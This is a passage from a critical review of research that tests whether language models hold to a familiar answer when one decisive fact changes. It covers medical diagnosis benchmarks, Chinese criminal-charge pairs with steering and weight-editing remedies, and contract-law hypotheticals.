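Even that imbalance may partly reflect how the measure works. A model that diagnoses a collapsed lung in every young man with chest pain, whatever his history, would get the base case of pair 100473 right and the altered case wrong, so it would count as trapped. If the pair ran the other way, from embolism to collapsed lung, the model would get the base case wrong and the pair would be excluded from the calculation. Chen and colleagues could test for this by reporting how often a model failed the base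 case but solved the altered one.

The check on the altered cases was also lenient. The judges knew the intended diagnosis and only had to decide whether the case made it "plausible and likely", not whether the familiar answer had become wrong, even though the scoring depends on that. The judges were also among the 15 models tested, but this doesn't seem to have helped them much. GPT-5 had the best robust accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than several models that weren't judges.

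The physicians' 96.1% approval rate is also inconsistent with the pass rates for individual criteria, which ran from 94.3% to 98.2%. Chen and colleagues say that a pair had to meet all seven criteria to count as valid, so the share of valid pairs can't be higher than 94.3%. The 96.1% may be an average, though the physicians clearly found most of the pairs acceptable.

Another weakness of simulated patients is that their records contain many statements of little diagnostic value. Liao and colleagues hid and revealed combinations of findings to see which ones moved five models towards or away from a diagnosis. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects on DDXPlus cases and judged 11 invalid, all involving a finding the patient did not have. For example, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently raised support for asthma and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve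 disorder. The young man's account contains the same statement, which a real doctor's notes would probably leave out unless travel mattered.

### Pairs written by clinicians

MamaBench avoids simulated patients. Three clinicians wrote its 217 pairs in the voice of a patient or parent, covering 371 conditions in pregnancy, childbirth and childhood. Adewuyi and colleagues tested five models without any added reference material:

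| Model | Base cases wrong | Bias Trap Rate (any failure) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 27.6% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 25.6% | 57.6% |

These rates count every wrong answer on the altered case, so the comparable figure for GPT-5 on MedEinst is about 71%, not 52%.

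The base-case error rates show how much of the failure may be ordinary difficulty. GPT-5.4 got 22.6% of all the base cases wrong, and 25.6% of the altered cases whose base case it had solved. The three-point difference suggests that it had little special difficulty with altered cases. The gap is about eight points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16 for Kimi K2.5. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because a model that has solved the base case presumably knows something about the subject and should do better than average on the altered case.

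The same organisation, HelpMum Africa, later tested its own model on these pairs, a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B adapted to maternal and child health. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Bias Trap Rate of 29.3% when the model answered directly and 23.3% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got both cases right in 63.6% of pairs, up from 53.5%. When it reasoned, the model could also write much more and got a second chance if it failed to finish, so the gains may not come from reasoning alone. Still, the benefit is clearer than it was for altered riddles.

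One pair of cases involves a newborn who is slow to pass meconium, a baby's first stool. In the base case, he is three days old and has passed nothing, his belly is swollen and tense, and he is feeding poorly. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. In the altered case, he is two days old, has passed stool after mild treatment, has a soft belly and is feeding well. The diagnosis is now meconium plug syndrome, a temporary blockage.

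The model's reasoning on the altered case included the correct conclusion that a plug was a better fit for a baby who was feeding well. The reasoning then alternated between the two diagnoses until it reached the length limit, and the model gave Hirschsprung's disease when the software prompted it for a final answer.

This pair also changes at least four things about the baby, although the clinicians tried to change as few as possible. A model that fails it has missed an entirely different clinical presentation, which is arguably worse than overlooking one line of a history. But a failure doesn't show which finding the model neglected, so this pair is a less precise test than pair 100473.

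Marking is another source of error. A language model compared each diagnosis with the answer key, accepting synonyms but rejecting answers that lacked an important detail. In the MamaReason study, it rejected "a benign ovarian cyst" when the key specified a particular benign ovarian tumour. Two clinicians reviewed 35 of the marked answers, chosen to include many failures. Of the 25 answers marked wrong, one clinician disputed nine and the other two. Neither disputed an answer marked right. They could see the automatic marks, which may have influenced them, and they often disagreed with each other. But because they disputed only answers marked wrong, the published failure rates are probably somewhat too high.

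### Do stronger models fail more often?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest base accuracy but also high Bias Trap Rates. Chen and colleagues call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness", where a prior is how likely a model judges a diagnosis to be before it weighs the details of the case. They argue that larger models learn the usual patterns so well that they filter out evidence against them.

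MamaBench seems to show the opposite, since the two models with the highest base accuracy have the two lowest Bias Trap Rates. But recalculating the MedEinst results to count any failure, as MamaBench does, removes most of the paradox, and stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to get the altered case wrong. GPT-5 fails 70.9% of the altered cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails 70.6% and Qwen3-32B 70.5%, while the small Lingshu-7B fails 78.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still does badly, at 79.5%, but Baichuan-M2-32B does worse and has a lower base accuracy.

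When GPT-5 failed an altered case, it gave the familiar answer 73% of the time, compared with 47% for Lingshu-7B. Either stronger priors or better medical knowledge could explain this difference. A capable model can usually narrow a case down to the two plausible diseases, so if it gets the case wrong, it is likely to give the familiar answer. A weak model is less able to rule out other diseases, so its wrong answers vary more.

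Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. The reported MamaBench results don't settle the question, because Adewuyi and colleagues don't say how many failures repeated the base diagnosis, though they could count these from the answers they already have.

### ECR-Agent

Each team also built a remedy. Chen and colleagues' ECR-Agent is a set of procedures around Qwen3-32B that makes the model check each diagnosis against the evidence.

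The model first names five possible diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned, so that the list doesn't depend on its first impression. The software then searches medical databases for features that separate the five diseases, and links every finding to the diagnoses it supports or contradicts. Next, the model works backwards from each disease to the findings it would expect, and an expected finding that is missing counts against the disease. Each diagnosis *d* gets a score:

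S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of evidence counts. The model bases its final decision on these scores, its first impression, and similar cases from a store of past experience.

Chen and colleagues filled that store by running the system on 853 training cases. When it got a case wrong, GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds of feedback, and the system saved the reasoning that led to correct answers. The table shows outcomes per 100 solved base cases. It includes MDAgents, which also ran on Qwen3-32B and is one of the two systems in which copies of a model confer.

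| System | Base accuracy | Altered case right | Familiar answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| With evidence checking | 55.5% | 36 | 38 | 26 |
| With evidence checking and stored experience | 69.5% | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| MDAgents | 29.7% | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Evidence checking helped in every respect. Stored experience raised base accuracy by another 14 points and robust accuracy from 19.94% to 24.21%, but it did not raise the share of altered cases that the system got right among those whose base case it had solved. The Bias Trap Rate also fell, which Chen and colleagues present as further progress, but at this stage the system was replacing familiar wrong answers with other wrong answers.

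MDAgents did as well as the full ECR-Agent by this measure. It gave the familiar answer slightly less often than Qwen3-32B alone, although Chen and colleagues say that systems like it amplify bias because their members reinforce a shared mistake. Its main weakness was on the base cases, where it lost more than ten points.

The stored experience also gave ECR-Agent an advantage no other system had, because the 853 cases came from pairs built the same way as the test. A base accuracy of 69.5% is suspiciously high if the two leading diagnoses were almost tied. Either the DDXPlus probabilities are unreliable or the system learned which diagnosis this dataset tends to assign to such patients. Testing ECR-Agent on MamaBench would help show whether the experience is useful elsewhere.

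The worked example raises doubts about the checking. ECR-Agent correctly changed the young man's diagnosis to an embolism, but partly for bad reasons. It treated his past clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, but a past clot doesn't rule one out. It also judged a collapsed lung less likely because the account mentioned no scan, although no scan showed an embolism either. Its table of evidence still lists a personal history of collapsed lung, which the alteration had removed.

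### Why a search finds the same pages

Adewuyi and colleagues focused on the reference material that a model receives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a library for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The software converts the question and each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's overall meaning. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

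Two accounts that differ in only a few details have almost the same overall meaning. The cosine similarity between the embeddings in a MamaBench pair is about 0.94, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A search therefore returns nearly the same passages for both babies with delayed meconium, despite the new findings. That would explain why retrieval fails to help, but it doesn't explain the original error. A good passage on delayed meconium might describe both conditions and how to tell them apart.

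Evidence-Anchored RAG is meant to make a model use the details of a patient's account. A small model first extracts facts from the account, such as risk factors and signs of severity. After an ordinary search for five passages, the software checks whether any of them is close in meaning to each fact. If none is, it searches for how that fact changes the management of the condition and adds up to three more passages. It then instructs the model answering the question to reason from the patient's account first, consider every finding, and overrule the passages if they don't fit.

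Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the altered case wrong in 46 of the 178 pairs whose base case it had solved, a Bias Trap Rate of 25.8%. With Evidence-Anchored RAG, it got 36 of 177 wrong, a rate of 20.3%. This is the best result on MamaBench so far, but the baseline was Claude without retrieval, so the method's extra instructions may account for much of the gain.

With GPT-4o, Adewuyi and colleagues tested the parts separately, and counted the outcomes for all 217 pairs:

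| Version | Both right | Only base right | Only altered right | Both wrong | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, five passages | 94 | 61 | 36 | 26 | 39.4% |
| With a check for uncovered facts | 94 | 61 | 37 | 25 | 39.4% |
| With the instructions only | 101 | 62 | 35 | 19 | 38.0% |
| Full system | 107 | 60 | 32 | 18 | 35.9% |

Checking for gaps had no effect unless the software also searched for the missing material. Both the instructions and the extra searches contributed to the result.

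However, the number of pairs in which GPT-4o solved only the base case hardly changed, from 61 to 60. The Bias Trap Rate fell mainly because the model solved 12 more base cases, which made the denominator larger. Evidence-Anchored RAG seems to have improved GPT-4o's diagnoses in general, without much reducing how often it got the base case right and the altered one wrong. The third column of the table also shows that models solve only the altered case often enough that MedEinst should report this result too.

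Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that ordinary retrieval does not protect against altered cases, because GPT-4o with retrieval had about the same Bias Trap Rate as Kimi K2.5 without it. These are different models, so a proper test would compare GPT-4o with and without retrieval.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, while diagnosing a patient, edits a finding in the record and measures how much the model's confidence in each diagnosis changes. A diagnosis has weak support if confidence in it barely changes when its supposed evidence is removed. The method raised average accuracy for all seven models tested, with the largest gains on difficult cases. The tests used ordinary patient cases, so it is still unknown whether the method makes models less likely to fall back on a familiar answer.

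### When the first diagnosis should stand

A remedy that makes a model give more weight to surprising statements could do harm when those statements are unreliable. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which the patient contradicts the objective findings. In one, blood tests indicate liver damage from alcohol, and the correct diagnosis stays the same even though the patient firmly denies drinking.

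GPT-5 abandoned 27.3% of its correct diagnoses under this kind of contradiction, and DeepSeek abandoned 5.9%. With only 40 cases, the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 kept to the familiar answer so often in MedEinst, but its changes here make it hard to describe the model as simply inflexible. Extra medical training raised the rate in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 27.3% to 50%.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to instructions about conflicting evidence. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model reversed one important finding in each case, for example by adding a pathology report that stated the opposite. Clinicians checked 25 cases and accepted 24. Adding instructions about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced unsafe overconfidence by 50.7 points in Claude Opus 4.8 and by 30 points in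 GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared to get worse. A hospital would need to test such instructions on the model it uses.

MedEinst and MamaBench present all the evidence at once, but doctors usually receive it in stages. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests nine models that could submit a diagnosis at any point, and some of their errors resemble premature closure in doctors. When a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, the researchers showed it the evidence it had not yet seen. It then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of those cases, depending on the model. Many of these errors therefore came from stopping too soon, which a test with complete case descriptions can't detect.

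An earlier estimate can also influence how a model interprets new evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) kept an intensive-care patient's current evidence fixed and changed only the risk stated beforehand. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% moved the models' estimates by 26.2 points. Such a shift can be justified, because if the earlier figure summarised real information and the new evidence was neutral, the estimate should have moved by the full 80 points. But Zeng and Zhang also found that when models revised their estimates after seeing an earlier judgment, the revision increased the error more often than it reduced it.

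## Criminal cases in which one changed fact removes the offence

Criminal law suits paired tests because a charge fails if any one of its conditions is missing. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used Chinese court records to build CAIL-MC, a set of 11,478 pairs covering 261 criminal charges. In each pair, the facts of the base case establish a named charge. The altered case changes one condition so that the charge is no longer established, and keeps the rest of the story as close to the original as possible. The model is given the facts and the charge and must classify the charge as established or not.

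Each case has only two possible answers, so a model that solves the base case and fails the altered one must have repeated the familiar answer. "Not guilty" here means only that the named charge fails. The defendant may still have committed another offence.

### Three ways for a charge to fail

Judges in China, as in Germany and Japan, assess a charge in three stages, and it must pass all three. They ask whether the conduct meets the legal definition of the crime (the elements of the offence), whether something justified it, such as self-defence (unlawfulness), and whether the person can be held responsible for it (culpability).

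*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a forerunner of CAIL-MC and gives an example for each of the three stages. DISC-Law, a Chinese legal model, got all three examples wrong.

| Stage | Facts | Why the charge fails | DISC-Law's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of the offence | A buyer of eucalyptus trees had 3 cubic metres felled without a licence | The crime starts at 10 cubic metres | Illegal logging |
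| Unlawfulness | Someone attacked with a folding knife grabbed it and stabbed the attacker | Self-defence | Intentional assault |
| Culpability | A thief took a customer's Prada bag while she was in a fitting room | The thief was under 16 | Theft |

In the base case of the logging pair, the defendant buys the trees and hires workers to cut them down without a licence, and the volume felled is at least 10 cubic metres. Nothing justifies the felling or casts doubt on the buyer's responsibility, so the charge stands. Zhang and colleagues had a language model lower the volume, and it changed the figure to 3 cubic metres. The buyer still hires workers to fell the trees without a licence, but the volume is too small to meet the definition of the crime, so the charge fails at the first stage and a judge needn't consider the other two.

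A model that didn't know the 10-metre threshold would convict in both versions out of ignorance rather than fixation. DISC-Law had a more basic problem, because it had never learned that "innocent" was a possible answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the existing datasets for predicting judgments contained only convictions, and that legal models trained on them gave every defendant a charge.

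The answer key can also be doubtful. In the second example, a court might ask whether the danger had passed once the person had the knife. Zhang and colleagues also treat deaf, mute or blind defendants as not culpable, which appears to be a legal mistake. Article 19 of China's Criminal Law allows a lighter punishment, or none, for a deaf-mute or blind person who commits a crime, but the act is still a crime. CAIL-MC drops this category and uses mental incapacity, age and unavoidable mistakes about what the law forbids.

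### How Wang and colleagues made the pairs

Wang and colleagues started with 20,055 cases from CAIL2018, a public collection of Chinese criminal cases. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed any wording that revealed the verdict, planned a way to defeat the charge, wrote the altered case and reviewed the result. The new fact had to cover every act that could establish the charge, so an alteration couldn't explain away one theft and leave another. In self-defence cases, the defendant had to be responding to an attack that was still going on.

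Removing an element of the offence is usually easiest, so the researchers first tried to remove culpability or unlawfulness. As a result, the changed fact removes culpability in 46.5% of the pairs, an element in 35.7% and unlawfulness in 17.8%. The mix in real courts is very different, so an overall error rate on CAIL-MC doesn't predict how often a model would go wrong in practice.

Eight master's students in criminal law then reviewed the 12,564 pairs that had passed the automatic checks, with two students on each pair. A law professor settled their 1,492 disagreements, and 11,478 pairs were kept. The reviewers had to decide whether the new facts were enough to defeat the charge. This is a stricter test than MedEinst's, which required only that the new diagnosis be plausible and likely.

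The two students agreed on 88% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 84% expected if each had kept 91% at random, roughly the share that survived. These trained readers evidently found some of the alterations debatable, even though they already knew which answer the writer intended. Asking other lawyers for a verdict on the altered cases alone would show how often the familiar answer is defensible.

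### Guilty by default

Two error rates describe the results:

- False-guilty rate = altered cases judged guilty ÷ all altered cases
- False-not-guilty rate = base cases judged not guilty ÷ all base cases

Both are necessary, because a model that acquits everyone has a false-guilty rate of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B-Base, on 1,150 test pairs. Based on their published percentages, Qwen judged both versions guilty in 617 pairs and GLM did so in 518, so Qwen wrongly judged at least 54% of the not-guilty versions guilty, and GLM at least 45%. The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Their overall scores imply that Qwen judged about 1% of the guilty versions not guilty, and GLM at most about 6%.

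If the test pairs have the same mix of stages as the whole dataset, the two models had different weaknesses:

| What the alteration changed | Qwen judged both versions guilty | GLM judged both versions guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the offence | about 30% | about 44% |
| Unlawfulness | about 88% | about 61% |
| Culpability | about 59% | about 40% |

Both did worst when the defendant had a justification. A self-defence case still describes a deliberate act and an injury, so a model that only matched the facts to the definition of the crime would convict. Ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain these errors, since self-defence is a well-known rule.

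But the models' verdicts may have depended little on the facts. In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the facts of each base case with a bare statement that the defendant was accused of the crime, which left no familiar story to mislead the model. Qwen still judged the charge established for 93.8% of these accusations, compared with 97.7% when it had the full facts.

Both models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. They are base models, which have had no post-training, and the main test took their verdicts without written reasoning. Their false-guilty rates are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would judge the same pairs.

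### How rarely Chinese courts acquit

A prediction of guilty is nearly always right in a Chinese criminal trial. *China’s 2022 Acquittal Rate Lowest in Two Decades* (2023), by the human-rights organisation Dui Hua, reports that courts acquitted 631 of 1,431,585 defendants in 2022, or 0.044%. From 2021 to 2025 they acquitted 3,221 people, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026). Acquittals were already rare before the release of CAIL2018. DW's *Acquittals fall in China* (2015) reports 778 acquittals in 2014 and a conviction rate of 99.93%. Zhang and colleagues found only guilty verdicts in the existing datasets, so the source data for these tests contain no acquittals.

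At the 2022 conviction rate, a program that convicted every defendant would agree with the courts in about 9,996 of 10,000 cases, and its errors would all be convictions of defendants who had a good defence.

Officials and lawyers disagree about why acquittals are so rare. Chinese prosecutors tend to attribute the low rate to good work, and Dui Hua reports that one in Beijing said capable prosecutors filter out weak cases before trial. A law firm cited in Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) says some judges convict on insufficient evidence but impose a lighter sentence and leave any appeal to a higher court. If that is common, a model trained on the court records also learns that insufficient evidence is enough to convict.

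These figures could explain why a model would default to a guilty verdict, but they don't prove that the default in Qwen and GLM came from this source. Both are general models, and a tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions would produce the same errors. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by asking whether the charge fails, so that "yes" means not guilty.

### Machine-written innocence and real acquittals

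Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, use "guilty bias" to mean a model's tendency to accept the prosecution's account as true. They used 3,412 real judgments from South Korean courts, 2,121 of them acquittals, to examine whether training on altered cases corrects this bias.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Zhang and colleagues' altered cases. Its false-guilty rate was 9.29% on test cases from the same source but 82.93% on the real acquittals. It also cleared 50.12% of the defendants whom the courts had convicted, so it found a larger share of the acquitted defendants guilty than of the convicted ones. The move from Chinese to Korean cases may explain some of this, but the model hadn't learned to recognise defences in general.

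Jeong and Lee blame the artificial alterations. In one, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building and continues until she no longer reacts. He thinks she has fallen asleep, and he locks the door when he leaves because he fears someone might come in and hurt her. He is meant to be innocent, but a reader might well convict him, and a model trained on such stories may learn to look for odd excuses.

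In the real acquittals, about 69% of defendants were cleared because the elements of the offence were not established, often for lack of proof. The model reads a description of the facts based on the prosecution's charges, which may omit the doubt that led the court to acquit. In those cases, "guilty" can be a fair reading of the text, which is a problem when using real acquittals as test cases.

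Jeong and Lee's remedy, also called OBJECTION, has one model play both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three legal stages, the judge gives a provisional verdict, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge decides again. The process stops as soon as the charge fails. In one Korean case, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, returned with a knife and slightly wounded the defendant. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes until the police came, and the man died. The model first judged this excessive. It changed its verdict after the lawyer pointed out that the attacker had kept struggling and making threats while the defendant called the police twice.

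On the real cases, OBJECTION lowered the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B's false-guilty rate to 16.69%, from 84.49% when the model worked through the stages without a lawyer. Its false-not-guilty rate rose from 9.99% to 31.29%, so part of the gain came from acquitting more often overall. Larger commercial models benefited less. The false-guilty rate fell from 76.75% to 61.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only from 59.71% to 58.46% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 36.73% to 46.39%.

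### Reversing a verdict inside the model

Wang and colleagues tried to change the model's verdict by altering its internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of text. The researchers took training pairs that the model had solved and subtracted its hidden states just before the answer in the base case from those in the altered case. This left a difference associated with the change of verdict.

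They averaged these differences for each legal stage and added each average, at a fixed strength, to the model's hidden states on altered cases where it had wrongly given a guilty verdict. Doing this in the middle layers made a guilty verdict less likely. Subtracting the average tended to make it more likely, and random changes of equal size had much less effect.

The researchers then searched in each case, up to a limit, for a push strong enough to reverse the verdict. They used 624 pairs set aside for tuning, in which Qwen had judged both versions guilty. With directions specific to each stage, the search succeeded in 70.6% of the cases about the elements of the offence, 83.2% of those about unlawfulness and 75.9% of those about culpability. GLM's success rates were lower, between 22.7% and 51.6%.

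The same push also weakened the correct guilty verdict on the matching base case. When the researchers removed every part of the push that affected correct guilty verdicts, Qwen's success rates fell to between 10.8% and 17.6%. A direction taken from one legal stage also worked on the other two, in both models. Much of the push therefore seems to act on a general leaning towards or away from guilt. The experiment doesn't show that the model had detected the self-defence or the thief's age and then failed to use it.

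### Limiting the damage

PROSE, the method that gives the paper its title, turns these temporary pushes into a small permanent change in the model's weights:

1. For each altered training case that the model wrongly judged guilty, PROSE combines the learned difference with the direction that lowers the model's guilty score fastest.
2. It shrinks the part of this push that also affects correct guilty verdicts by a fifth. Removing all of it would leave too little to reverse the error.
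3. It searches for a strength just sufficient to reverse the verdict.
4. It calculates a weight change that reproduces these pushes on the failed cases and has as little effect as possible on cases the model already gets right.
5. It limits the size of the change.

The fourth step minimises

‖ΔW·K − T‖²/n + μ‖ΔW‖² + Σ ωₐ‖ΔW·Kₐ‖²/nₐ

where ΔW is the change in the weights, K holds the inputs from the failed cases, T holds the desired pushes and n is the number of inputs. The middle term discourages large changes. The last adds a penalty for any effect on three protected groups: correct guilty verdicts, correctly solved altered cases from the same legal stage, and correct answers from the other stages. The weights μ and ωₐ set how much each penalty counts.

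The protection in the last term matters most. Without it, GLM's share of correct guilty verdicts fell from 94% to 3% on the base cases whose altered versions it had originally failed. Qwen's share fell from 91% to 41%.

The table compares PROSE with OBJECTION and with Debate-Feedback, in which several copies of a model debate the verdict. Each cell gives the false-guilty rate, then the false-not-guilty rate.

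| Method | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | about 54% / 1% | about 46% / 3–6% |
| Debate-Feedback | 36.87% / 5.65% | 37.13% / 16.70% |
| OBJECTION | 10.09% / 38.70% | 7.65% / 56.35% |
| PROSE | 8.43% / 8.61% | 15.04% / 10.61% |

OBJECTION removed most of the false convictions but cleared more than half of the guilty defendants when it ran on GLM. PROSE kept both error rates fairly low. It judged both versions correctly in 76.3% of the pairs for Qwen and 62.2% for GLM, counting only pairs in which the original model had judged both versions guilty. It did worst on changes to the elements of the offence, with figures of 56.9% and 42.2%. Those changes can involve anything from an amount to an intention, while most culpability changes probably follow a few patterns. For example, every alteration based on mental incapacity had to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation.

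A much simpler correction achieves part of this improvement. Wang and colleagues lowered the model's guilty score by the same amount in every case, choosing the amount that corrected as many altered cases as PROSE did. For Qwen, this reversed 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts, compared with 8.5% for PROSE. Qwen's accuracy rose from about 72% with no correction to about 87%, compared with 91.5% for PROSE. Many of Qwen's errors came from too low a threshold for conviction, since it already scored those altered cases as less guilty than most base cases. For GLM, the uniform shift reversed 24.3% of the correct guilty verdicts and PROSE reversed 7.1%, so a low threshold explains less of GLM's error.

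Ordinary fine-tuning on the training pairs beat all of these methods on the matched test, with about 99% accuracy for both models. But it didn't teach them to weigh evidence. Given only the accusation, the fine-tuned Qwen judged the charge established every time. It had apparently learned to acquit when the text contained the kind of excuse DeepSeek writes, and to convict otherwise. PROSE reduced convictions on a bare accusation to 10.3%, but it also lowered the share of fully supported charges that the model accepted from 97.7% to 86.1%.

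Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 200 cases from another Chinese collection, Criminal-S. Each case had two versions with enough evidence for the charge and two without, one of which was a bare accusation. PROSE lowered the false-guilty rate from 63% to 49.5% for Qwen and from 84.25% to 48.75% for GLM. The false-not-guilty rate rose to 13.75% for Qwen and 7.5% for GLM. On average, the edited models leaned towards not guilty when they had only an accusation, but still leaned slightly towards guilty when the text included much of the story but left out one indispensable fact.

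## Classic legal hypotheticals, precedents and statutes with altered terms

The pairs in CAIL-MC change the facts of a case but not the law. In contract law, the parties can often change the rule too. Many textbook rules apply only if the offer or contract doesn't provide otherwise, so a few words in an offer can make the textbook answer wrong.

Under the postal rule, for example, an acceptance sent by post binds both sides as soon as the sender posts it, whereas an acceptance normally takes effect when it reaches the person who made the offer. The rule goes back to *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), in which wool dealers offered fleeces by letter and asked for a reply by post. The buyers posted an acceptance, but the dealers sold the wool to someone else before the letter arrived. The court held that a contract already existed.

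*Holwell Securities v Hughes* (1974) limited the postal rule. Hughes had given a company an option to buy his property, which it could exercise "by notice in writing" to him. The company's solicitors posted a notice that never arrived. The Court of Appeal held that the option required notice to reach Hughes, so posting it was not enough.

Suppose Ann writes to Ben offering to sell him her piano. On 28 June, Ben posts a letter accepting the offer, but the letter gets lost. Do they have a contract? The table gives four versions of Ann's letter. This is an illustration, not a result from any model.

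| Version | Ann's letter | Correct answer | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | "Please reply by post by 30 June." | Contract on 28 June | Contract on 28 June |
| Harmless edit | The same, but she is selling a boat | Contract on 28 June | Contract on 28 June |
| Altered case, legal wording | "You may accept by notice in writing to me by 30 June." | No contract | Contract on 28 June |
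| Altered case, plain wording | "Post is fine, but there's no deal until your letter reaches me." | No contract | Contract on 28 June |

A model answering from memory would cite the postal rule, note that Ben posted his letter in time, and conclude that the letter's loss makes no difference. That conclusion is right for the piano and the boat, but wrong if Ann asks for "notice in writing to me" or says that there is no deal "until your letter reaches me".

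A test should include both altered versions. Anyone can understand the plain wording, but a person who has never heard of *Holwell* could easily miss the significance of "notice in writing to me", so an error on the legal wording might come from ignorance. A model could also get the legal wording right by remembering *Holwell*, because casebooks print it close to the postal rule.

### No controlled test of casebook hypotheticals

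Searches of law reviews and preprint servers have found no experiment that changes a decisive term in each of a set of standard casebook hypotheticals and compares a model's answers to the original and altered versions. It is therefore unknown how often a current model would apply the postal rule to Ann's altered letters.

The closest design seems to be FACET, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula that changes facts in US tort cases (claims for injury or other harm). *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) summarises its finding in one sentence, saying that models updated the importance they attributed to moderately standard factors but not to highly standard ones. A model with fixed textbook habits would behave this way. But a model can misjudge which factor mattered and still reach the right verdict, so the finding doesn't give an error rate for altered cases.

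The test closest in subject matter comes from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* by John, Singh and Panachakel (2026). They wrote 60 scenarios on Indian contract law, mostly based on the facts of established cases, and removed the names, dates and places. In early 2026 they gave the scenarios to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. Of the ten questions about offer and acceptance, ChatGPT answered all ten correctly, Perplexity nine and Meta AI eight.

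One of those ten questions, about acceptance by an instantaneous method, comes close to testing the postal rule. It draws on a 1966 decision in which India's Supreme Court declined to extend the rule to the telephone. ChatGPT answered it correctly, but the set has no matching question about an ordinary posted acceptance, so this doesn't show that the model could tell the two situations apart.

The last ten scenarios mostly concern a 2018 amendment to the law on specific performance, where a court orders a party to carry out a contract. Judges used to have discretion to grant or refuse it, but the amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suggest "precedent overfitting", meaning that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the models' answers.

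This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. ChatGPT got 7 of these 10 scenarios right and 46 of the other 50, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. One of the 10 is also a control question about an older rule. Not every error reverted to the old law, either. Perplexity invented a seven-day "cure period" where the amended statute requires 30 days' written notice. Pairing each scenario with a version set before 2018 would show whether the models knew the old rule and applied it to both.

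### Names and citations that should not matter

Changing the parties' names shouldn't change the answer to a legal question. *AFL-Law*, a 2026 set of tests based on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases, makes other changes that shouldn't affect the answer. It adds irrelevant signs of authority, uses more persuasive wording or translates the case. Such edits can show whether a model depends on legally irrelevant details, but not whether it would notice a decisive change, because the familiar answer remains right.

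Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, altered the questions in CaseHOLD to check whether models were simply recalling cases. CaseHOLD has 5,314 questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites an earlier case, followed by five statements, one of which is that case's holding, the legal point it decided. Arvin used GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names and citations in the passages with fictitious ones while keeping the legal reasoning.

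GPT-4o gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728. A model that recalled each holding from the case name would have done much worse, so the result is evidence against that kind of recall. The changes in the other 12% mostly cancelled out in the overall score, which suggests that many of them reflect general sensitivity to wording.

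However, about 90% of each passage stayed the same, and a model might recognise an opinion without its citations. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes a more thorough precaution. Models had almost certainly seen the original opinions, so OpenAI's o1 summarised 500 cases and changed the names.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated Arvin's test with newer models on 406 of the questions. He also tried showing the models the citation of the earlier case without the passage around it. The table gives accuracy for five of the ten models he tested.

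| Model | Original passage | Fictitious names and citations | Real citation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 50.0% |
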